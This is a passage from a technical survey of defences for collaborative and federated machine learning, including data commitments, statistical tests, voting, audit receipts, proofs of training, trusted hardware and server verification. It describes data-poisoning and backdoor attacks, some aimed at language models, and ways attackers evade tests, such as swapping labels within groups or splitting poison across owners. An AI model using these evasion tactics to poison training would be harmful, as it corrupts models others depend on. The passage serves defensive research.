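A commitment prevents an owner from changing its data later. This matters in data markets, where a seller could otherwise let a buyer evaluate one dataset and then deliver another. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses commitments when hospitals sell patient data together, so that each hospital's share of the payment is based on a score for the data it contributed.

If the data go into MPC, the parties also have to check that the hidden input matches the earlier commitment. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by recomputing a hash of the data inside MPC, which takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. A faster version in the paper checks a random sample of records with a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets an owner prove that a record belongs to the committed set. Like RoFL's sampled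 range proofs, this check can miss small changes. If an owner has replaced 0.1% of its records, a check of 300 records misses the change 74% of the time.

An owner can also commit to false data from the start. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes forged datasets from its threat model.

A signature from the source of the data offers more protection. If a laboratory signs every test result, a hospital cannot invent results without the laboratory's key. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check such signatures in MPC. The method works with any protocol based on linear secret sharing, which lets servers add hidden values without communicating. The hospital can still leave out results, and it can attach a false diagnosis to a genuine result unless the signature covers both.

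### Proving a statistic about hidden data

Where no trusted source signs the data, the parties can at least test whether they look plausible. Running such tests inside MPC is slow because every party takes part in every step. Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023), in *HOLMES*, observe that most of the work in a test concerns only one owner's data. The owner can therefore compute the statistic on its own machine and prove the result to the others, as follows:

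1. Each owner secret-shares its data for the training and commits to the same data for the proofs.
2. Only then do the parties reveal which tests they want, so no owner can adjust its data to pass.
3. Each owner shows that its shares and its commitments contain the same numbers.
4. Each owner proves its statistics in zero knowledge to every other party.
5. If a test compares several owners, a short MPC computation combines the proved statistics.

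For the third step, suppose an owner's data are 7 and 4, modulo 101, and it adds a random mask of 20. The parties then draw a random number, say 10, and compute from the shares

$$20 + 7 \times 10 + 4 \times 10^2 \equiv 86 \pmod{101}.$$

The owner proves that its committed numbers also give 86. If it had committed to 7 and 5, they would give 85. Like the earlier checks at a random point, this one almost always catches a mismatch, because HOLMES draws the random number from about $2^{62}$ possibilities.

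To see how a test works, take a hospital with five patients aged 34, 47, 51, 52 and 60. Their ages add up to 244, so the mean is 48.80. Division is difficult on hidden numbers, so the hospital proves instead that

$$5 \times 4880 \;\le\; 100 \times 244 \;<\; 5 \times 4881.$$

It proves its variance in a similar way. A t-test then checks whether two hospitals' means, $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, are close enough given their variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and their numbers of patients $N_1$ and $N_2$:

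$$\frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1 + s_2^2/N_2}} \;\le\; T.$$

HOLMES sets $T$ to 1.645 for large datasets. With 10,000 patients in each hospital and a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean ages can differ by at most about 0.35 years.

Tests on combinations of attributes are much harder. Chang and colleagues used bank records to check whether customers were balanced across age, job, marital status and education, which together have 37,500 possible combinations. The ordinary method has to update the counters for all combinations to hide which one a record belongs to, and this took about 100,000 seconds. HOLMES instead uses random projections. It gives each combination a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds up the signs of all records. If four combinations have the counts 3, 1, 0 and 2 and the signs +, −, − and +, the total is 4, whereas equal counts of 1.5 would give 0. HOLMES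 repeats this with 200 sets of signs, and large differences from the expected totals show that the counts are far from balanced. This reduced the test to 22 seconds.

The full set of tests on the bank data took 29 seconds for two parties with 41,188 records each. With two to ten parties, HOLMES was 77 to 264 times faster than running the tests inside MPC, even though it remains secure when all parties but one are malicious. The speedup depends on the test and was only two- to threefold for means and variances alone.

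### Poison that passes

Suppose a corrupt hospital wants the model to miss a disease in patients with an unusual feature. It relabels 100 such patients as healthy and 100 healthy patients as ill. No patient's age has changed, so the test of mean age gives the same result. A histogram of diagnoses also stays the same. A joint histogram of age group and diagnosis would reveal the swap, unless the hospital swaps diagnoses only within each age group. Chang and colleagues leave the parties to choose the tests and know of no systematic way to choose them.

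The same test of mean age would reject two honest hospitals whose patients are 52 and 53 years old on average, because even small differences are statistically significant in large datasets. The parties can allow a larger difference, but like a looser norm bound, this lets an attacker manipulate the inputs more without being rejected.

Chang and colleagues changed entries in a simulated dataset by one unit each to see how much corruption the tests tolerate. The histogram tests rejected the data once about 5% of entries were corrupt, the tests of the mean at about 10%, and the test of the variance at about 13%. The tests would probably detect larger changes at lower percentages. But *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) cites an attack that forced chosen misclassifications by poisoning just 1% of the training data, and Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks can need even less.

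HOLMES looks better in this comparison if the parties test each owner's data separately. If 20 owners hold equal amounts of data and one supplies all the poisoned records, poisoning 1% of the joint data means poisoning 20% of that owner's records. An attacker who controls several owners can divide the poisoned records among them, so that each has a smaller share.

Even someone who can see the data may be unable to remove the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend auditing models after training, in addition to defending the data.

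### Giving each owner one vote

Chaudhari and colleagues designed SafeNet to work without identifying poisoned data. Each owner trains a model on its own unencrypted data, sets aside a tenth for testing, and secret-shares the model and the test data. The servers test every model on everyone's test data and exclude those with low accuracy. To make a prediction, they run all remaining models on the hidden input and take a majority vote.

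When the servers train a single model on all the data, one owner's poison can influence every parameter. Under SafeNet, it influences one vote, however cleverly the owner has crafted its model. If the most common answer has $c_1$ votes and the runner-up $c_2$, the prediction is safe against any

$$t = \left\lceil \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

poisoned owners. With eight votes for "T-shirt" and two for "trousers", two owners cannot change the answer, while three could force a tie.

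The table shows results for ten owners, one with poisoned data, who trained a classifier on pictures of clothing. The training times assume four servers, one of which may be malicious, and ten passes through the data.

| | One model trained in MPC | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on the servers | 13,925 s | 356 s |
| Time per prediction | 3.5 ms | 26 ms |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Success of a backdoor | 100% | 0% |
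| Success on chosen images that are easy to classify | 100% | 0% |
| Success on chosen images that are hard to classify | 100% | 32% |

SafeNet's servers save so much time because the owners train the models themselves on unencrypted data, and the table excludes the owners' computing time. Predictions take longer because the servers have to run ten models instead of one. If the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared layers once, which removes most of this delay.

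Hard images remain vulnerable because the honest models already disagree about them, so one extra vote can decide the outcome. The general guarantee reflects this. If each honest model errs on at most a fraction $p$ of inputs and the models err independently, $m$ owners can tolerate up to

$$\frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

poisoned ones. Five hospitals can tolerate two if $p$ is at most one in six, and otherwise only one or none. Independence is a strong assumption, since models trained on similar data tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

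Voting also limits what honest owners can learn from one another. On CIFAR-10, SafeNet's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 65% for a model trained on the combined data. With ten owners, its answer was both correct and safe against any one poisoned owner on only 51.9% of images, and against any two on 39.8%. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, its model is likely to be outvoted whenever the disease appears, just as an attacker's model would be. Accuracy also falls as the owners' data become less alike. In extreme cases, the owners can detect this early through the tests after training and switch to ordinary training in MPC, but they then lose the protection of the vote.

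### Keeping receipts for a later audit

Some poisoned data will pass the tests, and the owner who supplied it may later deny it or replace the evidence. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Arc, a system that ties together the training data, the model and each prediction.

Before training, each owner commits to its dataset, and the servers check that the commitment matches the shares. After training, the servers commit to the model and to the random numbers they used, since an attacker can also influence a model by changing the order of the training data. The servers and owners sign these commitments, which together form a receipt. When a client requests a prediction, the system adds commitments to the input and the answer, and the client keeps the extended receipt, which is about 720 bytes regardless of the size of the model or dataset.

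A client who doubts a prediction can present the receipt and ask for an audit. The owners enter their data again, and the model's operator enters the model. The auditing servers compare these inputs with the commitments, then compute the agreed audit on the hidden values. If an owner substitutes a clean dataset, the mismatch reveals which owner did so. The protocol also identifies anyone who deliberately breaks off the audit, because otherwise a guilty owner could avoid being identified by disconnecting.

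One possible audit tests fairness. For a rejected loan application, the servers can create many variants that should get the same answer, for example by changing the applicant's sex, and test statistically whether the prediction stays the same. Other audits estimate which attributes, records or owners influenced a prediction most.

Like HOLMES, Arc compares data with commitments at a random point, but it uses a single short commitment for an entire dataset. The next table compares Arc with two older methods (recomputing a hash inside MPC and committing to every number separately). It shows the time for one pass through the training data with three semi-honest servers on a fast local network. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures for the language model and some of those for the older methods.

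| Model | Parameters | Training in MPC | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s | 570 s |
| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h | 22 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9 million | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h | 8 days |
| BERT, a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

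Arc adds about 4% to the training time of the smallest model and 0.1% to that of the largest. Its overhead matters more for predictions, where the checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. The delay ranges from a few seconds for small models to a few minutes for the language model. Such delays are acceptable for a loan decision but not for a service that must answer immediately.

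### Tracing a bad prediction to an owner

Arc finds the responsible owner with a method from *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022). For each owner, the servers briefly retrain a copy of the model to remove the influence of that owner's data, a process called unlearning. If the suspicious prediction then weakens or disappears, that owner probably caused it.

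Rose and colleagues show that this can fail when two owners supply the same poison, because removing either one's data leaves the other's in place. Their system, UTrace, leaves all the data in place and measures how closely the direction in which each training record pushed the model matches the direction that makes the wrong prediction more likely. It then scores each owner using only that owner's most relevant records, so that thousands of harmless records do not hide a few poisoned ones. The servers reveal scores for owners but not for single records, because a record's score could disclose whose data were in the training set. Rose and colleagues report that UTrace was effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware classifiers.

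After training, Arc requires the owners to keep their datasets and enter them again, but some owners may no longer be available, and privacy laws may require others to delete their data. UTrace's operators instead store a compact record of the training, split into shares.

Neither method can prove that an owner acted maliciously, because models also make ordinary mistakes and an honest hospital with unusual patients can look guilty. Filters on updates have the same problem with unusual patients. Somebody has to decide how high a score justifies an accusation, and Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent owner. Tracing begins only after someone notices a bad prediction, and a backdoor may have caused harm by then.

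### What each defence needs

| Defence | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the data | A commitment made before the owner has a reason to cheat | Data that were false from the start |
| Signature by the source | A trusted source that signs each record | Omitted records and errors at the source |
| HOLMES | Agreement on how honest data should be distributed | Poison that leaves the tested statistics unchanged |
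| SafeNet | Similar data among owners, and enough data for each to train a useful model | Attacks on inputs where honest models disagree |
| Arc | Receipts, and owners who keep their data | Bad predictions that nobody reports, and poison shared by several owners |
| UTrace | Stored records of the training | Bad predictions that nobody reports |

For five hospitals with very different patients, strict distribution tests would reject honest members, and voting would lose much of what the hospitals hoped to learn from one another. Signatures and tracing suit them better, because their records often come from laboratories that could sign them, and a contract can specify what happens to a hospital that an audit identifies. Tracing does little to deter anonymous phone users, who can return under new accounts. SafeNet does not suit phones either, because they often hold too little data to train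 a useful model alone. The main defences left for phones are admission checks and norm bounds.

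## Verifying that a client did the training it reports

Admission checks and norm bounds don't show whether a client trained at all. A free-rider can send a little noise, and an attacker can choose an update's values directly, as long as the update's norm is within the bound. Ruling this out requires evidence of how the client produced its update.

### The exact claim

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined a proof of training as a zero-knowledge proof that a committed model results from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. For a client in federated learning, the claim becomes

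$$\Delta w_i = \text{Train}(w, D_i, r;\, \Pi) - w,$$

where $w$ is the model the server sent out, $D_i$ is the data behind the client's commitment, $\Pi$ is the agreed procedure (number of steps, learning rate and so on), and $r$ stands for random choices such as the order of the examples.

A client can exploit anything the claim doesn't fix. It can try many orders and submit the update it likes best if it is free to choose $r$, or invent a dataset to suit each round if it can commit to new data every time. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) suggests that federations register each client's data commitment when the client joins. The proof must also be about the same update that enters the masked sum, or the client could prove one update and submit another.

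Even a fully specified claim doesn't cover whether the data are true. For example, a model might have one parameter, $w = 3$, and predict a result $y$ as $w \times x$. The client has one record, $x = 2$ and $y = 10$. The prediction of 6 is 4 too low, so the gradient is $-4 \times 2 = -8$. With a learning rate of 1/4, the parameter rises to 5, and the update is +2. If the client submits −2 without changing the record, it cannot prove the claim. But if it first changes the record's result from 10 to 2, the prediction is 4 too high, the gradient is 8, and correct training gives an update of −2, which the client can prove.

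The client may also have left out inconvenient records, or two clients may have committed to copies of the same dataset without being detected, because commitments to equal data look unrelated. Only tests of the data or signatures from the data's source address these problems.

### How a proof covers one training step

The client writes the training step as equations between hidden numbers. In the example, with prediction $p$, error $e$, gradient $g$ and new parameter $w'$, these are

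$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad 4(w' - w) = -g.$$

The client commits to all the values and proves that every equation holds. A neural network needs billions of equations, but most belong to matrix multiplications, whose entries are long sums. Provers handle these sums with the sumcheck protocol.

Suppose the client has committed to the list 3, 5, 2, 7 and claims that it adds up to 17. The two halves add up to 8 and 9, so the client sends the line $8 + t$, which equals 8 at $t = 0$ and 9 at $t = 1$. The server checks that $8 + 9 = 17$ and picks a random $t$, say 10. The client then merges each number in the first half with its partner in the second, which gives $3 + (2-3) \times 10 = -7$ and $5 + (7-5) \times 10 = 25$. These add up to 18, as they must, because the line equals $8 + 10 = 18$ at $t = 10$. The client and server keep halving the list, as MPC servers do when they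 check many multiplications at once, until one number remains, which the server checks against the commitment. A client that claims a total of 20 has to send a false line, which the server almost always catches because it picks $t$ at random.

Exponentials and similar functions don't break down into a few multiplications. For these, the client proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. To show that the hidden values 2, 5 and 2 all come from a table of the numbers 1 to 5, it commits to how often it used each entry and proves, for a random $\beta$, that

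$$\frac{1}{\beta+2} + \frac{1}{\beta+5} + \frac{1}{\beta+2} = \frac{2}{\beta+2} + \frac{1}{\beta+5}.$$

A hidden 7 would add $1/(\beta+7)$ to the left side, and no choice of counts on the right could make the two sides equal for more than a few values of $\beta$.

These proofs use whole numbers in a large finite field, while graphics processors (GPUs) train with short floating-point numbers. The prover therefore has to redo the calculation in a format its hardware handles slowly and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter language model allocates 2.9 TB of memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB processor only because the prover works through one layer at a time.

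### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They combined short proofs for additions and multiplications with MPC-in-the-head for steps such as rounding. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover runs an MPC protocol among imaginary parties on its own computer, commits to every party's records, and opens the few that the verifier picks. The verifier detects cheating if the opened records contradict each other, but learns nothing about the data because it sees only a few parties' records.

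Proving took about 70 minutes for 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, not counting a preparatory phase that the researchers did not time. That is about 4,200 times as long as the training itself, which took about one second. Almost nine tenths of the proving time went into checks that depend only on the data, and the owner can reuse these checks when it trains another model.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to neural networks with a system called Kaizen. After each training step, the prover creates a proof that the step was correct and that the proof for all earlier steps was valid. The latest proof therefore covers the whole run, and it stays the same size however long the run lasts. Proving one step with 16 images took 22 minutes in an early version, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*,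 cite about 15 minutes. A client with 1,600 images needs 100 steps to go through them once, so proving that pass would take 25 to 37 hours.

The fastest provers of 2025 and 2026 gain much of their speed by proving less training. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only small additions to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA can train two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 entries, instead of all 16.8 million, and add their product to the original. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the forward pass, the gradients and the parameter changes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports shorter times and, like Kaizen, folds all steps into one final proof, but Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't state the size of its model.

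| System | What it trained | Time to prove | Size of the evidence | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 min for the whole run | Under 350 MB | 27 s |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 15–22 min per step | 1.36 MB for any number of steps | 0.1 s |
| zkLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion parameters, LoRA | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Commitments of 136–233 MB | 1.9–3.7 s |
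| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model of unstated size, LoRA | 17–31 s per step | 0.22 MB per step, 4.1 MB for the run | 8 ms per step, 0.2 s for the run |

Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, reran that system's code under its newer name, VeriLoRA. For a seven-billion-parameter model, proving one training step took 38 seconds with a text of 64 tokens (word fragments), 5,000 times as long as the plain training step on the same machine. With 2,048 tokens, it took 253 seconds, 11,100 times as long as the plain step. Verification took 12 to 40 seconds, much longer than originally reported.

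The original tests used a single training example per step. A hospital that trained on 100 examples of 2,048 tokens this way would need about seven hours of proving per round for a little over two seconds of training. A group of hospitals with suitable GPUs might accept that for a few rounds of fine-tuning, but a phone could not hold the model.

### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor can check a client's training without proofs by repeating some of the work. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model, and the auditor recomputes selected stretches of training between them. This is a problem for federated learning because the auditor needs the training data and because its results won't exactly match even an honest client's.

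The mismatch comes from rounding. With three significant digits, $1000 + 4$ rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If a machine adds the two fours first, it gets $1000 + 8$, which rounds to 1010. Processors add numbers in different orders, so the auditor has to accept small differences.

A forger can exploit this allowance. Suppose the auditor accepts results within a distance of 1, and someone who stole a finished model wants to claim to have trained it. If the stolen model is 50 units from a random starting point, the forger can invent 100 intermediate versions, each half a unit from the last, and report training examples chosen to change the model very little. When the auditor repeats the training from one version, the result is about half a unit from the next version, so it passes.

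OPFL, the system by Su and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives a client less room. The server sets the starting model in each round, the client commits to its data before training begins, and everyone knows the training settings. The protocol has the following steps:

1. Before training, the verifiers run about 100 honest steps both on a GPU and inside MPC, and record how far the resulting gradients differ.
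2. In each round, the client trains on its own GPU, publishes a commitment to its gradient, and secret-shares the gradient among a committee of verifiers.
3. The committee checks inside MPC that the shares match the commitment.
4. Only then does a random draw decide which clients to audit. An audited client secret-shares the training examples for that round, and the committee repeats the training step inside MPC without seeing them.
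5. If the gradients differ too much, the committee rejects the contribution and the client loses a deposit. The committee reveals only whether the client passed.

If honest differences are usually around 0.001 and occasionally reach 0.02, limiting only the largest difference would let a client shift every entry by 0.02. OPFL therefore also sets limits at 21 percentiles of the differences, including the median, so only a few entries can be far off. With 20 calibration steps, the limits rejected up to 32% of honest work in one test, but with 100 steps they rejected none.

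Su and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knew the limits could change one correct prediction with a single update. The attacker failed in all 200 attempts on each of three models, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Under an L2 norm bound like RoFL's, the same kind of attack succeeded in 90.5% of attempts on a small image network and 7% on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for norm bounds, because changing one prediction right after an update is much easier than planting a lasting backdoor.

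The runtime estimate is less convincing. For five clients that train a network of 61,700 parameters for 1,000 rounds, Su and colleagues estimate that repeating all the work in MPC would take 1,920 seconds and auditing 1% of it would take 19.5 seconds. They give 12,190 seconds for a comparable zero-knowledge system, but extrapolated that figure from another paper that used different hardware. The estimate for OPFL also leaves out communication and apparently the commitment check in step 3, which applies to every gradient. Repeating 1% of the work would take 19.2 seconds, which leaves only about 0.3 seconds for 5,000 such checks, and hashing data inside MPC is slow.

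The committee also has to be trustworthy. Su and colleagues assume that its members follow the protocol and that not enough of them collude to reconstruct the data.

### The chance of catching a cheat

The calculation is the same as for RoFL's random sample of entries. If the committee audits each contribution independently with probability $p$, a client that cheats in a fraction $f$ of $T$ rounds escapes every time with probability $(1-p)^{fT}$. It therefore gets caught with probability

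$$1 - (1-p)^{fT}.$$

For 1,000 rounds, this gives:

| Rounds in which the client cheats | 1% of contributions audited | 5% audited | 10% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | 99.997% |

Auditing 1% of contributions is therefore a reasonable defence against habitual free-riders but a poor one against an attacker who needs only one round, as the backdoor attacks on unbounded averages did. A norm bound helps by forcing the attacker to attack over more rounds. In the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a bounded attacker needed about 75 rounds before the backdoor for barred 7s worked half the time. Over that many rounds, 1% audits would have a 53% chance of catching at least one update that the attacker made up instead of producing by training. But no audit catches the version of this attack that uses only mislabelled data.

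The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. For a client that skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of 1.76 times the value of the saved computation if the committee audits 1% of contributions, and 1.11 times if it audits 10%. This works for free-riders, whose gain is small and easy to estimate. If a backdoor were worth $1 million to an attacker, the same calculation would give a deposit of about $1.76 million with 1% audits. Deposits are also a weaker deterrent to an attacker with many phones than to an attacker with a single machine. If 100 phones cheat once each, 1% audits catch one of them on average, and the attacker loses one deposit.

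### Attestation by the client's processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it is running. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the agreed training program.

A bare hash shows which program the client loaded, but not when it ran or whether someone interfered with it. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), the server sends each client a new random number every round. The signed report must contain this number, so the client can't resend an old update with its old report. The report also includes a log of the order in which parts of the program ran. The server compares this log with the order that correct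 training would produce and checks that settings such as the learning rate stayed fixed.

Attestation is much faster than proofs. *ExclaveFL* (2024) reports less than 12% overhead compared with unprotected training, while the proofs for language models multiply the time by thousands. ExclaveFL's signed records connect every step from the clients' data preparation to the server's aggregation, so an auditor can check the whole chain.

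In return, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, either by observing side effects such as timing or by tampering with the machine, and manufacturers often exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This matters more for clients than for cloud servers, because a malicious client owns the machine and has plenty of time to take it apart.

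*ExclaveFL* reduces the risk by using protected areas whose software holds no secrets that an attacker could leak. This is possible because a client already knows its own data, so the protected area only has to prevent changes to the computation. But the processor still needs a key to sign its reports, and anyone who extracted that key could attest to training that never took place. An outsider is unlikely to extract a key from five hospitals that keep their servers in their own locked rooms, but an attacker could buy a phone and work on it undisturbed.

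A system can also combine replay with trusted hardware. Xia and colleagues describe one that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes a model and later recomputes randomly chosen parts inside a TEE. It slows training by 11% to 36%, but for a model with 14 billion parameters it must store 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples.

### Proving less than the whole training

A defender may not need to know every step that led to an update. Liang and colleagues' method lets a trainer prove how well a finished model performs. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model with 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second.

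This is no faster than proving a training step. Xia and colleagues measured 95 seconds for one fine-tuning step of a model of the same size on text of the same length. It saves work because it needs only one proof, however many steps the training took. A server could test clients' updates this way, but a backdoor would pass unless the test included its trigger, and a free-rider that copied a good model would also pass.

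In *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), each client tests its model on its own hidden data and proves the result. This keeps the test data private and requires no agreed test set, but it lets a malicious client choose test data that suits its attack. For example, a client that labels barred 7s as 1s in both its training and its test data can truthfully prove an excellent score. To avoid delays, clients send their updates before the proofs are ready and have two rounds to supply the proofs, so the system may use an update before anyone has verified it.

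*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) requires clients to prove that they ran a defence against backdoors. It is designed for split learning, in which each client holds the first and last layers of a network and a server runs the large middle part. The clients take turns, and each one receives several recent versions of the client-side layers, trains the most trustworthy one further and adds the result to the set. It then gives every version a risk score, discards the highest-scoring one, and proves to the server that it followed these steps. The scores come from a frequency analysis, which rewrites the parameters as a sum of slow and fast waves and looks for patterns that backdoors tend to leave.

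An attacker must therefore either run the filter, which may throw out the poisoned version, or fail the proof and get caught. The researchers report that fewer than 6% of backdoor attempts succeeded in tests that included attackers who knew about the defence. They also report that the defence added less than ten seconds on the client's side with a million parameters. But the proof guarantees only that the client applied the filter, so a backdoor that leaves no unusual pattern would pass with a valid proof.

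PoCoFL generalises this approach. Before training, the participants agree on a policy, and each client attaches a proof that its contribution complies. The policy can be a norm bound, or it can concern the hidden data or earlier versions of the model. For example, a hospital can prove that its local model reaches an agreed accuracy on its committed records, or that learning a new disease hasn't made the model much worse at recognising the old ones. The server must separately prove that it combined the contributions as agreed.

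George and colleagues intend this for regulated fields such as medicine, where institutions have to show how they developed a model. Auditors can repeat the checks later without seeing any patient data. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include protection against poisoning, take effect in December 2027. George and colleagues acknowledge that PoCoFL admits any contribution that satisfies the policy, even one that doesn't improve the model. A hospital can satisfy an accuracy policy with records it has made up.

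## Verifying the server's work

Even after every client's proof has passed, a server can publish any model it likes. The bounds and proofs for single-server systems restrict only clients, and even *Armadillo* guarantees a correct sum only if the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server can therefore add a whole backdoor to the finished total instead of hiding it in a series of small updates.

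*SoK* (Korneev and Ramon, 2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning, lists three ways to falsify a sum: leave out an update, replace one, or insert an extra one. A server can also change the weights used in an average. Suppose clients A, B and C submit 4, 3 and 2, so that the average is 3. Leaving out C raises it to 3.5, and giving A half the weight and B and C a quarter each raises it to 3.25. Masks make some of this harder, because they cancel only if the server counts each update exactly once. But the server can still pretend that C has disconnected, or change the total after removing the masks.

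### Different models for different clients

A malicious server can also interfere at the start of a round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different clients, chosen so that the sum of their updates reveals information about one client's data. Every client trains correctly on the model it received and the masks cancel as they should, so the attack works even with a flawless aggregation protocol, however many clients take part.

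Clients can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received. Each client signs its hash and sends it to the others through the server, and everyone stops if the hashes differ. The signatures keep the server from altering the hashes, as long as clients know one another's public keys in advance. A hash and a signature together are about 100 bytes, so with 1,000 clients, each client downloads only about 100 kB. The main drawback is an extra round of messages when clients can't combine the comparison with the exchange of keys for their masks.

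Pasquini and colleagues also propose a method that needs no extra round. Each client in a pair derives its mask from the pair's shared secret and the model it received. If clients A and B received the same model, their masks cancel. Otherwise, A adds one random-looking number and B subtracts an unrelated one, which leaves the server with a meaningless total.

Neither method stops a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. To prevent that, the clients have to check the sum of the updates and compute the next model from it themselves. Pasquini and colleagues point out that checking the sum achieves little if the server alone computes the new model. Five hospitals that take part in every round can easily do both steps, but a phone that joins for a single round has no earlier model to start from, so it has to rely on someone else's check.

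### Checking a sum with commitments

Clients can check a sum without seeing one another's updates if their commitments are additive, which means that

$$C(a + b) = C(a) \cdot C(b).$$

Pedersen commitments have this property. In the toy group modulo 23, where a commitment to $m$ with the random number $o$ is $2^m \times 3^o$, the three clients might publish the following:

| Client | Value | Random number | Commitment |
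|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Combined | 9 | 18 | $9 \times 12 \times 18 \equiv 12$ |

The server learns the two totals, 9 and 18, through secure aggregation and announces them. Each client multiplies the three commitments, gets 12, and confirms that $2^9 \times 3^{18}$ is also 12 modulo 23. If the server announces 10 instead of 9, the second calculation gives 1. If it leaves out C and announces 7 and 12, the calculation gives 16. To pass off a total of 10, the server would have to replace 18 with another total for the random numbers that makes the result 12. Such a total is easy to find modulo 23, where 0 works, but finding one in a group large enough for practical use would require computing a discrete logarithm.

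This check has three gaps. If the server claims that C dropped out, A and B will leave C's commitment out of the product and accept 7 as the total. C can object if the server publishes a list of participants, but A and B can't tell whether C really lost its connection.

C can also make an honest server look as if it cheated by committing to 3 but entering 2. Almost all the schemes in Korneev and Ramon's survey avoid this problem by assuming that clients are honest or semi-honest. RoFL and ACORN-detect include proofs that tie each commitment to the masked update, and a verifiable scheme that allows for malicious clients would need something similar.

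The third gap arises when the server controls a client. The server can have that client commit to a huge update, so that the manipulated total equals the sum of the committed updates. If the commitments came with norm proofs that all clients could check, each client the server controls could add at most one update of length $B$.

### From VerifyNet to signatures and tags

*VerifyNet* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) is an early system for checking sums. The server must give each client a proof of the total, and the system tolerates clients that drop out. According to Korneev and Ramon, each client sends five additional values with its update, and the server adds these up and returns the results for the check. The extra traffic grows with the size of the model.

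VeriFL, also from 2020, reduces this traffic. Each client computes one short hash of its update and shares it with the other clients. Multiplying the hashes gives the hash of the summed updates, so the clients can check whether the product matches the hash of the total the server announced. The extra traffic for each client depends on the number of clients but not on the length of the update.

VeriFL can also check several rounds together. Suppose the server announces totals of 9 and 5 in two rounds. The clients might draw the random weights 2 and 3 and test only the combined total, $2 \times 9 + 3 \times 5 = 33$, against the hashes combined with the same weights. A false total would almost certainly fail this test. Checking ten rounds at once saves nine long hash computations, but a client may train on a false model for several rounds before it finds out.

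More recent designs replace the hashes with signatures or tags. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) adds signatures to ordinary masked aggregation. Each client signs its update with its own key, and the server can combine the signatures into one that is valid only for the true total. For a model with a million parameters, signing took 2.8 seconds per client and checking took about 10 milliseconds. Each client's ten signatures took up 2.8 kB. These times exclude the masking and come from a machine with 32 virtual processors, so a phone would take longer. The scheme also relies on a trusted party to generate the public parameters. If the check fails, the clients have to discard the round.

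Signature schemes must prevent a server from reusing old signatures. Korneev and Ramon found that some earlier schemes would accept a total made up of updates that clients had signed in previous rounds. Including the round number in each signed message prevents this.

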